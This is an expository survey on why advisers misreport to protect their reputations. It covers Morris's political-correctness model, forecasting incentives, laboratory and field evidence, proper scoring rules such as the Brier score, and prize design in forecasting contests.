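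The check does have some value, mostly through its effect on the biased broker. In the middle row, an impartial broker with a favourable signal expects a reputation of about 0.42 from saying "buy", compared with 0.40 with no check, so her temptation to say "don't buy" hardly shrinks. A biased broker who says "buy" despite an unfavourable signal expects only 0.33, so lying lowers her expected reputation by 0.34 instead of 0.27. She therefore has a reason to lie less often, and the less she lies, the smaller the impartial broker's temptation becomes.

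Once impartial brokers start to pander, though, checking advice against outcomes can reward their mistakes. Suppose they suppress a fifth of their favourable signals while biased brokers behave as before. A broker who says "don't buy" then has a reputation of 0.68 if the advice proves right and 0.76 if it proves wrong, because the brokers who wrongly warn people off a good asset are mostly impartial. Morris's Proposition 1 shows more generally that, in any equilibrium where advice carries information, a safe answer such as "don't buy" earns at least as much reputation when it proves wrong as when it proves right.

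### How concern for the future can end communication

The impartial broker may resist the temptation to pander because she also cares about today's investment, which suffers if she misleads the investor. With the numbers in the middle row, and if she cares only about the quality of his two decisions, she stays honest unless the second decision matters about 26 times as much as the first. If biased brokers always lie, that threshold falls to about 12 times. Those ratios look extreme for two similar decisions, but a minor recommendation early in a long career could easily meet them. Morris points out that the first-period results hold whatever makes advisers value their reputation, including promotion, a renewed contract or political ambition.

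Under Proposition 2, the investor learns nothing in the first period if the second decision is important enough relative to the first. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the impartial broker hardly cares about today's investment and that some information still gets through. She must sometimes say "buy", and since she cares so little about today's investment, she would say it only if it barely hurt her reputation. That is possible only if the two kinds of broker behave almost identically. But then "buy" would still persuade the investor with almost no damage to the broker's reputation, so the biased broker would say it every time and the two would no longer behave alike.

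When impartial advisers care more about being distinguished from biased ones, it becomes impossible to tell the two apart. This seems odd, because in many models of signalling a person who cares enough can make a sacrifice that an impostor would not. Here the sacrifice is the harm that a false "don't buy" does to the investor's decision. That harm shrinks as impartial brokers say "don't buy" against their evidence more often, because the investor reads less into the words. The biased broker also stops saying "buy", because it now does more damage to his reputation and the investor no longer believes it.

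The investor's decisions get worse, but they don't become biased toward investing too much or too little. He knows how brokers behave and allows for it, so he still invests one half on average. As a share of what the broker knows, the loss is largest when today's decision matters least.

A longer relationship doesn't reliably help. An impartial broker who always told the truth would eventually earn a high reputation, but if she is patient, she loses little by lying early to earn it sooner. Morris constructs an example with an endless series of decisions in which even an almost perfectly patient broker would not always be honest.

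### Whether the investor should remember

Morris distinguishes three effects that determine whether the investor would gain by promising to ignore what he learns about the broker. Biased brokers lie less when they have a reputation to protect (the discipline effect), and the investor learns something about which kind of broker he has (the sorting effect). But impartial brokers may start to lie (the political correctness effect).

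The middle row of the table shows roughly how large these effects are. The average squared error of the investor's decision is 0.25 if he hears nothing and 0.1875 if every broker is honest. If brokers ignore their reputation, the error is 0.229. If they care about it and the impartial ones stay honest, discipline lowers the first-period error to 0.213. Sorting lowers the second-period error only from 0.229 to 0.228, partly because the investor in this model can't use what he has learned to replace the broker. If concern for the future ends communication, the first-period error returns to 0.25 and he learns nothing about the broker. So remembering helps the investor when today's decision is important enough to keep impartial brokers honest, and can hurt him when it isn't.

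### What would restore honesty

Morris goes through the assumptions that produce this result, and relaxing any of several would bring honesty back or make it more likely.

If the broker's signal were never wrong, the investor could treat any broker whose answer turned out false as biased, and both biased and impartial brokers would tell the truth if they cared enough about the future. When the signal is nearly perfect, a biased broker who values her future will rarely risk a lie, so an impartial broker gains very little by giving the safe answer. Proposition 2 still applies, however, if the impartial broker cares enough about the future. A verification scheme cannot improve anyone's information, but its organisers can choose questions that a well-informed adviser can answer with almost certain accuracy.

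It would also help if the broker could prove afterwards what her signal had been, because the audience could then check whether she reported her evidence instead of whether events bore her out. But Orzach (2025) shows in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* that an adviser who can't fabricate evidence may still withhold it. Suppose that impartial researchers come across a certain finding 30 per cent of the time and biased ones, who look harder for it, 60 per cent. If there are equal numbers of each, the chance that a researcher is impartial falls from one half to one third or less once she publishes the finding, even though nobody disputes the data. If researchers care enough about their reputations, both kinds suppress the finding, sometimes even when they and the decision maker would all prefer the decision it supports. Orzach's motivating case is the economist Roland Fryer, who alleges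 that Harvard colleagues told him he would ruin his career by publishing data showing no racial disparities in police use of high-level force.

In Orzach's model, researchers report honestly again if they value their reputation enough and commit to a disclosure policy before they see the data. The audience can then take any policy short of full disclosure as a sign of bias. About a third of economists who run randomised trials already file plans saying which outcomes they will report. Researchers usually can't hold themselves to a plan, so a journal or funder has to enforce it. A verification scheme could do this if it registered evidence as well as answers.

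An adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake is harder to find. She dislikes lying even when nobody believes her, so her aversion to it does not weaken as trust declines.

The kind of bias suspected also matters. If the investor thinks his broker is as likely to be biased against the asset as in favour of it, neither answer avoids suspicion, so an impartial broker can report her signal. This works when there are only two possible answers, but on a finer scale advisers would crowd toward the middle. An impartial broker can also be honest if the investor suspects her of being a saboteur who wants him to be wrong, as in earlier models by Joel Sobel and by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque. A correct "buy" then counts in her favour, because a saboteur would have advised against a good asset. The people running a scheme cannot choose which bias an audience suspects, and checking outcomes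 can clear an adviser suspected of wanting people to fail, but not one suspected of always wanting the same decision.

The remaining condition is a contract that pays for accuracy, which a verification scheme can supply directly. In the middle row of the table, an impartial broker with a favourable signal loses about 0.25 of reputation by saying "buy". She has a 75 per cent chance of being right if she says "buy" and a 25 per cent chance if she doesn't, so honesty raises her expected pay by half the bonus for a correct call. To offset her loss of reputation, the bonus would have to be worth about 0.5 of reputation to her, or somewhat less if it also made biased brokers lie less. The investor has to fix the formula in advance, as developers do when they train an AI system on verified answers, because if he reasons sensibly, his opinion of her will still fall after a correct "buy". In many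 of the settings Morris has in mind, such as public debate or refereeing for a journal, nobody signs such a contract.

### Doubts about ability as well as integrity

Audiences usually wonder whether an adviser is competent as well as unbiased. *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2019) models a politician who is unsure about both. Some advisers have an informative signal and others have one no better than a coin flip, and advisers do not know which kind they have. After seeing the advice and the outcome, the politician keeps the adviser or hires another.

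When advice is checked against outcomes, strong career concerns favour honesty, the reverse of Morris's result. If the politician keeps only advisers who were right, biased and unbiased advisers both do best by reporting their signals. But because both types then behave alike, the politician learns about their ability and nothing about their bias. A biased adviser can give accurate advice in every period before the last and leave the politician no surer of her integrity than at the start. In the last period, she has no career left to protect, so she recommends whatever suits her.

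When career concerns are milder, biased advisers lie some of the time, and that can leave the politician better informed about whom to keep. Suppose that half of all advisers are biased and that signals are right 70 per cent of the time on average. A biased adviser who lies about half of her unfavourable signals is right only 60 per cent of the time. If the politician keeps everyone who was right, the share of unbiased advisers rises from 50 to 54 per cent. This rise comes from the correct safe answers, since a correct suspect answer alone would still lower the share to 45 per cent. Pavesi and Scotti therefore conclude that a politician who cares mostly about future decisions may prefer some lying now, provided it comes mainly from biased advisers.

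Advisers may not be honest even when they care a great deal about their careers. In an earlier version of the paper, Pavesi and Scotti (2017) describe a patient who ignores whether a doctor's advice proved correct and leaves any doctor who recommends a lucrative treatment. An unbiased doctor then never recommends it, even to a patient who needs it. This can also be an equilibrium, so an audience may sensibly ignore an outcome it can see.

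*Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) adds a third period to Morris's model and a third type of adviser, who always tells the truth. If biased advisers are eager enough to pass for this honest type, they give the safe answer whenever it is true. An unbiased adviser can then set herself apart by giving the suspect answer when it is false, so an adviser who says something unpopular is not necessarily being frank. This cannot happen with only two periods.

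An organisation might respond by publishing its advisers' conflicts of interest. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, compare three disclosure policies for a panel whose members file named reports before the outcome is verified. Each member wants a reputation for ability but has a tie, such as a consulting contract, that makes one answer more comfortable. The auditor can keep the ties secret, publish each member's tie, or publish only how many members lean each way. On a large panel where almost everyone follows their own interest, the career incentive to follow evidence against one's tie is four times as strong under secrecy as under naming, and five times as strong when only the count is published. Naming does worst because when someone with a known tie reports in line with it and is wrong, the audience blames the tie and thinks no less of her ability.

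As long as members report in the same way, the audience learns as much about the state from the count as from the full list of names. One practical difficulty is that outsiders must not be able to guess who has which tie, which seems unlikely for a well-known scientist with industry funding. Another is that, under all three rules, there is still an equilibrium in which every member follows their own interest.

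### Evidence that people misreport to look impartial

*Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, by Chung and Harbaugh, reports the most direct laboratory test. Eighty students at Indiana University played experts or clients. The expert knew which of two projects was better for the client and recommended one. The client could take either project or an outside option that paid the expert nothing. When clients knew that the expert earned $8 from either project, experts falsely recommended the second project in only 10 per cent of cases where the first was better. In another treatment, half of the experts earned $10 from the first project and $5 from the second, and clients could not tell which experts these were. The unbiased experts then falsely recommended the second project 51 per cent of the time. They learned to do this as the rounds went on.

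Clients seem not to have noticed the rise in lying. They accepted 72 per cent of recommendations for the second project, when the actual rate of lying justified about 66 per cent. Chung and Harbaugh treat that gap as an open question because they ran only four sessions. Lying rose in all four, but the experiment tests only part of Morris's argument. Each pair met only once, and a suspicious client could walk away immediately, so experts were protecting a sale rather than a reputation that later outcomes might repair.

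Chung and Harbaugh's experiment supports telling clients how experts are paid, while Lukyanov and Salakhov find that disclosing conflicts of interest can backfire. These results are compatible. Disclosure protects an unbiased expert from suspicion, but it also gives a biased one an excuse for being wrong. The experts in the experiment had no use for an excuse because they had no reputation for ability at stake.

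Even when no adviser is involved, people also avoid true statements that a liar would make. In *Lying to appear honest*, Choshen-Hillel, Shaw and Caruso (2020) had participants play a game of chance in private and report their wins for money. Those who won very often reported fewer wins than they had, even though this lost them money. Further studies showed that others did suspect very high reports of being exaggerated, so the worry about appearing dishonest was reasonable.

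*Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) compared college students' private and public answers to political questions. According to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, students at two University of California campuses rated statements on subjects such as Confederate statues and illegal immigration. The researchers promised some students anonymity and told others that fellow students might see their answers. The public answers shifted toward the views that students thought acceptable and carried 30 to 50 per cent less information about what they believed. Other students, who guessed their peers' private views, tended to take the public answers at face value unless the researchers drew attention to the social pressure. No later event could settle these opinions, so the study does not show whether checking advice against outcomes would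 preserve any of the lost information.

Other evidence suggests that the theory overstates the harm. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models an extreme case in which the wish to look good eliminates all the gains from a relationship unless everyone involved takes a long view. *Is Reputation Good or Bad?* (Grosskopf and Sarin, 2010) reports a laboratory game in which reputation could in theory help or hurt, and which varied whether new partners could see a player's past choices. Reputation seldom did harm. When players could protect their reputation only by hurting the other player, they usually chose not to, out of concern for that player. This is close to Morris's condition that some advisers dislike misleading people whatever it does for their reputation. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment, too, 8 of the 40 experts lied less than a fifth of the time when lying would have benefited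 them.

Cricket provides field evidence from skilled judges whose decisions others can check. International matches normally use umpires from neutral countries, but during the pandemic home umpires returned, under heavy scrutiny and with technology available to review their decisions. *Can Awareness Reduce (and Reverse) Identity-Driven Bias in Judgement?* (Chowdhury, Jewell and Singleton, 2023) studied leg-before-wicket decisions, in which the umpire judges whether a ball that struck the batter's leg would have hit the stumps. The home team's usual advantage in these decisions disappeared. Compared with the neutral umpires of earlier years, home umpires seemed to favour the visitors, most of all in marginal cases. An umpire suspected of favouring his own side has the same reason to lean the other way as the impartial broker has to say "don't buy". However, some stadiums were empty, which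 removed the pressure of a home crowd, and an umpire may also correct for a bias he fears in himself.

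## What still goes wrong when every outcome is known, and how scoring helps

Suppose the merger analyst's clients always learn what happened before they judge her, and nobody suspects her of a hidden stake. This time everyone, including her, starts out 90 per cent sure the deal will go through. Her signal, which is right 70 per cent of the time, points to failure. Out of 1,000 deals with these odds, 900 go through and 100 collapse. Her signal points to failure in 270 of the 900 and 70 of the 100. So when her signal points to failure, the deal still goes through in 270 cases out of 340, or about 79 per cent.

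If she has to answer "yes" or "no", "yes" is the better bet. After a favourable signal she would be 95 per cent sure and would also say "yes". Her clients hear the same answer either way, so they stay 90 per cent sure, even though her evidence could have helped them. A client who can insure against a collapse for 15 cents per dollar of cover should buy when the risk is 21 per cent, but not when it is 5 or 10 per cent.

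Her prior is outside the 30 to 70 per cent range in which a signal of this quality could change her mind. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that outside this range babbling (advice that carries no information) is the only equilibrium, even though the audience sees every outcome.

Clients would give her credit for a "no" that proved right, but the chance of that is too small to justify the risk to her reputation. Suppose that half of all analysts have signals that are right 90 per cent of the time, the other half have signals no better than a coin toss, and she doesn't know which kind she is. If clients assumed that a "no" honestly reported her signal, a correct one would raise the probability they give to her being good from 50 to 64 per cent, and a wrong one would cut it to 17. A "no" has a 21 per cent chance of being right, so it would lower that probability to about 26 per cent on average, while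 saying "yes" like everyone else would leave it at 50.

### Why experts can convey only part of what they know

The difficulty remains even when the adviser can name any number instead of answering yes or no, as long as the audience judges her by its own opinion. Economists call this situation reputational cheap talk, meaning that what she says matters to her only through what the audience concludes about her ability.

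Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, consider a forecaster who predicts a quantity such as economic growth. Suppose everybody expects growth of 2 per cent, her private evidence, or signal, points to 4 per cent, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 3 per cent. If the market takes forecasts at face value, it will infer from a forecast of 3 that her signal was 4. It will then compare that signal with actual growth, because good forecasters have signals close to the truth. She expects growth of about 3, so a signal of 4 will probably look too high. She would rather the market thought her signal was 3, which she can achieve by forecasting 2.5.

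The market understands this temptation and stops taking her figures at face value. In equilibrium she can't fool it or credibly tell it everything she knows. In one informative equilibrium, she says only whether her signal was above or below 2 per cent. If the market's initial uncertainty has a standard deviation of one percentage point, "above" amounts to a forecast of about 2.6, whether her signal was 2.1 or 5. By their formula, such a report delivers about 64 per cent of the reduction in squared error that full honesty would bring. An outsider who tested these forecasts for bias would find none, because they are right on average given what they convey, though they are less precise than she could have made them.

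In their more general paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when evidence varies continuously, full honesty is almost never an equilibrium. An adviser can be honest if the audience has no prior view or if her signal is perfect. She can also be honest if her signal is either exactly right or worthless, because then only the answer she received has any real chance of being exactly right. In a companion paper with a particular kind of signal, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the adviser can convey at most two distinct messages, which show the direction of her evidence but not its strength.

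These results assume the adviser knows no more about her own ability than the audience does. An adviser who knows she is good has a reason to exaggerate, because good forecasters have better evidence and so depart from the consensus more often. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest this might explain why older forecasters, who have had time to find out how good they are, make bolder predictions.

Pandering also builds up when advisers speak in turn. Suppose a line of analysts faces a yes-or-no question that starts at 50–50. Each has a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time and reports it honestly whenever honesty is an equilibrium. If the first two say "yes", the audience is 84 per cent sure that the answer is yes, and the third analyst and everyone after her will say "yes" whatever their signals. If the first two disagree, the audience is back at 50–50 and the process starts again. A herd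 eventually forms, and about 16 per cent of such herds are wrong. This happens even though all the analysts know that the outcome will be revealed and that clients will judge them by it.

### A laboratory test

The experiment by Meloso and colleagues included one prior that permits honesty and one that doesn't. Ninety-four participants at Bocconi University in Milan played 64 rounds as either reporters or evaluators, with new partners each round. Each ball came from one of two urns with equal probability. In the informative urn, the colour of a ball's shell always matched the colour of its core. In the other urn, the two colours were unrelated. The reporter had to report a blue shell as blue but chose in advance what to report for an orange one. The evaluator saw her report and the core, then estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned one euro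 cent for each percentage point of that estimate.

Under the mild prior, six cores in ten were blue, and a reporter who saw an orange shell had good reason to report orange. Under the strong prior, eight cores in ten were blue, and even an orange shell had a blue core in four cases out of seven. A reporter who saw an orange shell under the strong prior was therefore in the same position as the analyst who gets a "no" signal and still believes "yes".

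In the later rounds, once participants had some experience, reporters chose the truthful plan 49 per cent of the time under the mild prior and 37 per cent under the strong one, a difference in the predicted direction. Given how evaluators actually behaved, telling the truth raised a reporter's rating by 2.4 percentage points relative to misreporting under the mild prior and lowered it by 10.4 points under the strong one.

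Only 15 per cent of reporters switched between truth and misreporting as the theory predicts. About 30 per cent told the truth most of the time under both priors, including the one where it cost them money. Meloso and colleagues think an aversion to lying may explain this. Another 41 per cent misreported most of the time under both priors.

Evaluators also behaved unexpectedly. Under the strong prior, more reporters said "blue" regardless of their shell, so a "blue" that proved wrong was weaker evidence against them. A rational evaluator who knew how reporters behaved would have rated a wrong "blue" at 44 per cent under the strong prior and 40 per cent under the mild one. The actual averages were 30 and 35 per cent respectively. Evaluators seem to have treated wrong reports as lies and right ones as honest. This mistake discourages pandering by making a false "blue" riskier, but it was too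 small to make honesty the better strategy.

Another 95 people played as reporters against computerised evaluators. When the program treated every report as true, truth-telling under the mild prior rose to about 66 per cent. Under the strong prior it hardly changed, as the theory predicts. When the program started with no assumptions about reporters and learned from experience, reporters behaved just as those facing human evaluators had.

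In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Ottaviani concludes that firms should trust experts more when the question is more uncertain. When a firm already has good information, advice is less valuable and less trustworthy. This is a problem for anyone who wants experts to warn of unlikely disasters, because the audience is already nearly sure they won't happen.

### Getting an expert to say "I don't know"

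Sometimes an expert has no evidence to suppress. In *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2020) consider a regulator who asks a scientist whether a chemical is harmful. Competent scientists can tell whether the research literature contains an answer and, if it does, find it. Incompetent scientists can do neither. The regulator makes the best decisions if every uninformed scientist says "I don't know", because she can then choose a moderate restriction.

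Suppose that half of all scientists are competent, that 30 per cent of such questions are answerable, and that the chemical is harmful with probability 60 per cent. If everyone were honest, then out of every 100 scientists, all 50 incompetent ones and 35 of the 50 competent ones would say "I don't know". A scientist who said it would therefore have a reputation of 35/85, or 41 per cent.

Suppose instead that the regulator later learns whether the chemical is harmful. An uninformed scientist who guesses "harmful" is right 60 per cent of the time, and the regulator is then certain he is competent. When he is wrong, the regulator learns only that he was uninformed, which he would have admitted by saying "I don't know". Guessing therefore earns him at least 76 on average, compared with 41 for admitting he doesn't know. Backus and Little prove that an expert who cares only about his reputation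 never admits uncertainty under this kind of check.

Their proof relies on an assumption about what the regulator may believe. A competent scientist facing an unanswerable question has the same chance of guessing right as an incompetent one, so they require the two to behave alike, which means the regulator can't treat a wrong guess as proof of incompetence. A harsher regulator might do so anyway. That wouldn't help in this example, because guessing would still earn 60, but it could if nearly all scientists were competent and nearly all questions unanswerable. The word "never" therefore depends on the assumption, but scientists would be tempted to guess even without it.

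What helps is for the regulator to learn whether the question was answerable. If it wasn't, anyone who claimed to know the answer was bluffing, even if he guessed correctly. A competent scientist with an unanswerable question can now say "I don't know" and be sure that the check will vindicate him. An incompetent scientist has to gamble:

- If he says "I don't know", he has a 70 per cent chance that the question was unanswerable, in which case he keeps a reputation of 50, and a 30 per cent chance that it was answerable, which exposes him. He expects 35.
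- If he guesses, he looks competent when the question was answerable and the regulator catches him when it wasn't. He expects 30.

So he admits his ignorance too. For this to work when the regulator checks only the difficulty of the question, scientists must also care at least a little about the decision itself. Otherwise those who do know the answer have no reason to give the right one. If the regulator checks both the answer and the difficulty, scientists don't need to care about the decision.

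Candour is easier to get when questions are hard. If half of the questions were answerable, incompetent scientists would say "I don't know" only half the time, and if more than two thirds were, only competent scientists would ever say it. Easier questions can also lead to worse decisions, because incompetent scientists guess more often, which makes every confident answer less reliable.

Peer review can supply this kind of check, as can a manager with enough training to recognise when data cannot answer a question. Sometimes an event does too. If a late accident decides a very close election, that suggests nobody could have predicted the result. Consultants know the incentive to bluff. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, quotes the basketball executive Daryl Morey, who told interviewers at the consulting firm McKinsey that he wasn't certain of his opinions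 and was faulted for not being certain enough.

### Paying by a proper scoring rule

The analyst who is 79 per cent sure is in a similar position to the scientist, because "yes" and "no" leave her no way to say how sure she is. The remedy is for clients to ask her for a probability and commit in advance to grading it by a formula instead of by their opinion of her. The commitment matters as much as the format. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that their growth forecaster would report honestly if the market had committed to judging her only by the size of her error.

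The best-known formula is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. If the forecaster gives probability y to an event, and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, her score is

(y − x)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose that she believes the event has probability p. Her expected score is

p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = p − 2py + y² = (y − p)² + p(1 − p)

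Her report doesn't affect the term p(1 − p), which measures how uncertain the event is. The term (y − p)² is zero when she reports her belief and positive otherwise. So only an honest report gives her the lowest expected loss. A rule with this property is called strictly proper. There are infinitely many such rules, because any strictly convex function generates one (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*). *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives the logarithmic score as another example. It grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so the penalty is infinite if she calls something impossible and it happens.

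After a "no" signal, the analyst expects a Brier score of 0.163 if she reports 79 per cent, 0.175 if she repeats her clients' 90 per cent, and 0.206 if she announces certainty. Lower scores are better, so she reports 79 per cent. After a favourable signal she reports 95 per cent. Her clients can therefore tell which signal she received, which a yes-or-no answer concealed.

However, the incentive to be honest is weak for small exaggerations, because the average penalty grows with the square of the gap between the analyst's forecast and what she believes. If clients pay her $1,000 times one minus her score, reporting 90 instead of 79 costs her about $11 on average. If she gains more than that by agreeing with her clients, she will agree with them. The payment therefore has to be large compared with what she hopes to gain from their good opinion.

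Two smaller problems come from the payment itself. An analyst who dislikes risk would move her forecast toward 50 per cent, where her pay varies less. Clients can prevent this by letting the score set her chance of winning a fixed prize, since everyone prefers a better chance of the same prize. Meloso and colleagues paid their evaluators by a rule of this type. The timing of payment can also distort forecasts. *Time preference effects in forecasting (2026)* gives the example of a forecaster who predicts whether a player, Alice, will win a series of matches, when one of her ways of winning would end the series early. An impatient forecaster gives extra weight to the outcome that pays sooner and overstates Alice's chances. If a merger takes a year longer to close than to collapse, and the analyst discounts money by 10 per cent a year, her best report falls from 79 to 78 per cent. Paying on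 a fixed date removes the problem.

### Calibration and informativeness

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time. Weather forecasters are known for this, and audiences can check it without understanding how they work. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. An analyst who says "90 per cent" about every merger in the example is perfectly calibrated, but tells her clients nothing they didn't already know.

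The Brier score measures both qualities. We can group an analyst's forecasts by the number she gave and let p in the formula above be the share of deals in each group that went through, instead of her belief. Her average score then splits into a calibration error, (y − p)², and the uncertainty that remains within each group, p(1 − p). The table shows this split for three analysts who receive the same signals.

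| Analyst | Forecast after "yes" signal | Forecast after "no" signal | Calibration error | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the prior | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Reports her belief | 95% | 79% | 0 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Exaggerates | 100% | 50% | 0.031 | 0.084 | 0.115 |

A client who has learned to correct for the exaggerator's habit gets as much information from her as from the honest analyst, yet she scores worse than the analyst who just repeats the prior. The scores of the honest analyst and the one who repeats the prior differ by only 0.006. By a rough calculation, it would take about 340 mergers for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error, so an audience that hears a dozen forecasts a year can't use scores to distinguish moderate skill from none.

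Calibration alone is also a poor test because a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass it in the long run, whatever happens. The statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra proved this in 1998. It holds even against an opponent who knows her method and chooses the outcomes to make her fail, as long as she can randomise her forecasts and the opponent can't foresee the random draws.

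In a simple version of the method, the forecaster uses only the values 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent, and records how often it rained after each. It can't have rained less often than she said after a forecast of 0, or more often than she said after a forecast of 100. So the scale must contain either a value with an accurate record or a pair of neighbours, say 30 and 40, where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. If she finds an accurate value, she announces it. Otherwise she chooses between the neighbours by tossing a weighted coin. Rain would worsen the record at 30 if she had picked 30, but improve the record at 40 if she had picked 40, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right weights, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whether or not it rains. Her errors therefore grow more slowly than the number of days, and a finer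 scale makes the remaining error as small as she likes.

Such a forecaster would not beat an informed rival on the Brier score. If nine in ten mergers go through and she has no idea which, then nine in ten will go through whatever probability she gives. To be calibrated, she must say about 90 per cent every time, which gives her a Brier score of 0.090.

A good Brier score does not prove skill either, because it depends on the questions. *Who has the best probabilities? (2025)* describes a hypothetical "savant" who knows the true probability of everything. On a question whose true probability is 50 per cent, even the savant loses 0.25 on average, while an analyst who repeats the prior on our mergers loses 0.09. Scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions, which naturally leads organisers to rank forecasters and reward the best.

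### Prizes for the top forecaster

Ranking forecasters undoes much of the good that a proper score does. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters competing for a prize that goes to whoever scores better. One thinks an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and the other thinks it has a 90 per cent chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20 per cent chance. If she instead reports a probability above 90 per cent, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80 per cent chance. A Brier score still determines the winner, but she now cares only about beating her rival's score.

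The same happens with forecasts of a quantity. In a large contest that rewards the closest guess, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that every forecaster puts too much weight on her private evidence. Moving away from the consensus slightly lowers her chance of being exactly right, but if she is right, she shares the prize with fewer rivals. The growth forecaster whose honest figure is 3 per cent would announce about 3.2. With the same evidence, she would have announced 2.5 to a market that assumed her forecast was honest.

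People do play contests this way. Kaggle, a company that hosts data-science competitions, runs one each year on the American college basketball tournament. Its 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, called its top 2 per cent "superforecasters", which creates a milder incentive of the same sort.

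*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions (2024)* shows that in some settings forecasters still misreport in equilibrium even with many events, chiefly when their scores stay close enough for the weaker forecaster to have a chance. Organisers have tended to assume that a large number of questions solves this problem, since luck matters less over a long contest. A leader with a few questions left can also protect her lead by copying her nearest rival, so *Who has the best probabilities?* recommends that everyone submit all forecasts in advance.

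Exaggeration does not always harm the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a result that, in one model, the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. Each honest forecast partly reflects the shared prior, so averaging them gives the prior too much weight, and exaggeration corrects this. But better methods of combining forecasts can make the same correction directly, using honest reports.

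The simplest fix is to pay each forecaster according to her own score. Organisers rarely do this, because one large prize attracts more attention and is cheaper to administer. Netflix's $1 million prize for predicting film ratings would have received little news coverage if the company had split it into thousands of small payments.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single winner can make honesty strictly best if its rules leave nothing to chance. A forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, while such a contest has only a finite number of possible results, so some changes in her report make no difference to whether she wins. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and scores rescaled so that 1 is best and 0 is worst, each one's chance of winning is

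1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others)

These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. A forecaster can't influence the others' scores, so she maximises her chance by maximising her own expected score, which she does by reporting what she believes. In the example of the two forecasters, the one who believes 80 per cent has, by her own estimate, a 50.5 per cent chance if both are honest and a 48.5 per cent chance if she announces certainty instead.

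A prize that the better forecaster wins 50.5 per cent of the time barely tests skill. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches certainty as the number of questions grows, but it can do so slowly. Suppose that these two disagree in the same way on 1,000 unrelated questions and that 80 per cent is always the correct probability. The lotteries pick the better forecaster about 62 per cent of the time. Adding up their Brier scores would pick her almost every time if both reported honestly, but a prize for the highest total gives them a reason not to.

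Some later designs therefore allow a little dishonesty. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters (2021)* calls a contest approximately truthful if a forecaster always does worse by reporting a probability more than a small margin away from her true belief. An organiser who can tolerate an error of two percentage points can choose a contest that keeps reports within that margin. This definition and the repeated lotteries were designed for events that forecasters regard as independent. Real events often aren't, since a credit squeeze that stops one merger may stop a dozen. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events (2023)* extends the approximate approach to correlated events.

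## Weather and sports forecasts, checked within days

Few advisers outside contests and laboratories work under a scoring rule. Most face an audience that sees what happened and judges their advice accordingly. Weather forecasters and sports columnists face that judgement within days, and Gentzkow and Shapiro use both as evidence that quick checks restrain pandering.

### Rain and temperature forecasts in the United States

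The main evidence on weather comes from the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the decision theorist Robert Winkler. In 1965 the National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide. This gave meteorologists very large sets of probability forecasts to check, which Murphy and Winkler's review *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984) describes as unique to the field. Their earlier paper *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) concluded that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities. According to Gentzkow and Shapiro's summary of the results, it rained roughly 20 per cent of the time when forecasters gave a 20 per cent chance of rain.

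The forecasts were also informative. Meteorologists measure this with a skill score, the percentage by which forecasts improve on the Brier score of someone who always forecasts the average frequency of rain. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) cites a skill score of about 31 per cent for the National Weather Service forecasts in the 1977 paper.

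The temperature results are just as good, but they are harder to attribute to public scrutiny. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, asked four experienced National Weather Service forecasters for a range of temperatures and the probability that the day's high or low would fall inside it. According to Gentzkow and Shapiro, the ranges in Murphy and Winkler's later studies contained the actual temperature almost exactly as often as the forecasters said they would. But these were experiments, and *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* explains that the service's public forecasts still gave a temperature or a range with no probability attached, so viewers could not have kept the forecasters honest about the probabilities.

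The National Weather Service also graded its own public forecasts. Cooley, Zbar and colleagues, in *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1973 to March 1978*, compared the forecasts of the service's local offices with the guidance that its national centre sent them. The local offices did better, though by a shrinking margin. An office that skewed its forecasts to please local viewers would have risked a worse score at headquarters. The good calibration of American rain forecasts may owe more to experts recording and checking the outcomes than to the public noticing whether it rained.

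### Football picks in New York and Boston

Gentzkow and Shapiro themselves raise another objection, that audiences who enjoy hearing what they like may make an exception for weather. People act on a weather forecast and soon suffer from its mistakes, and the economist Edward Glaeser has argued that psychological biases matter less when more is at stake. So Gentzkow and Shapiro turned to newspaper predictions of professional football games, where the outcome comes quickly and readers have strong feelings, but mistakes do most of them little harm.

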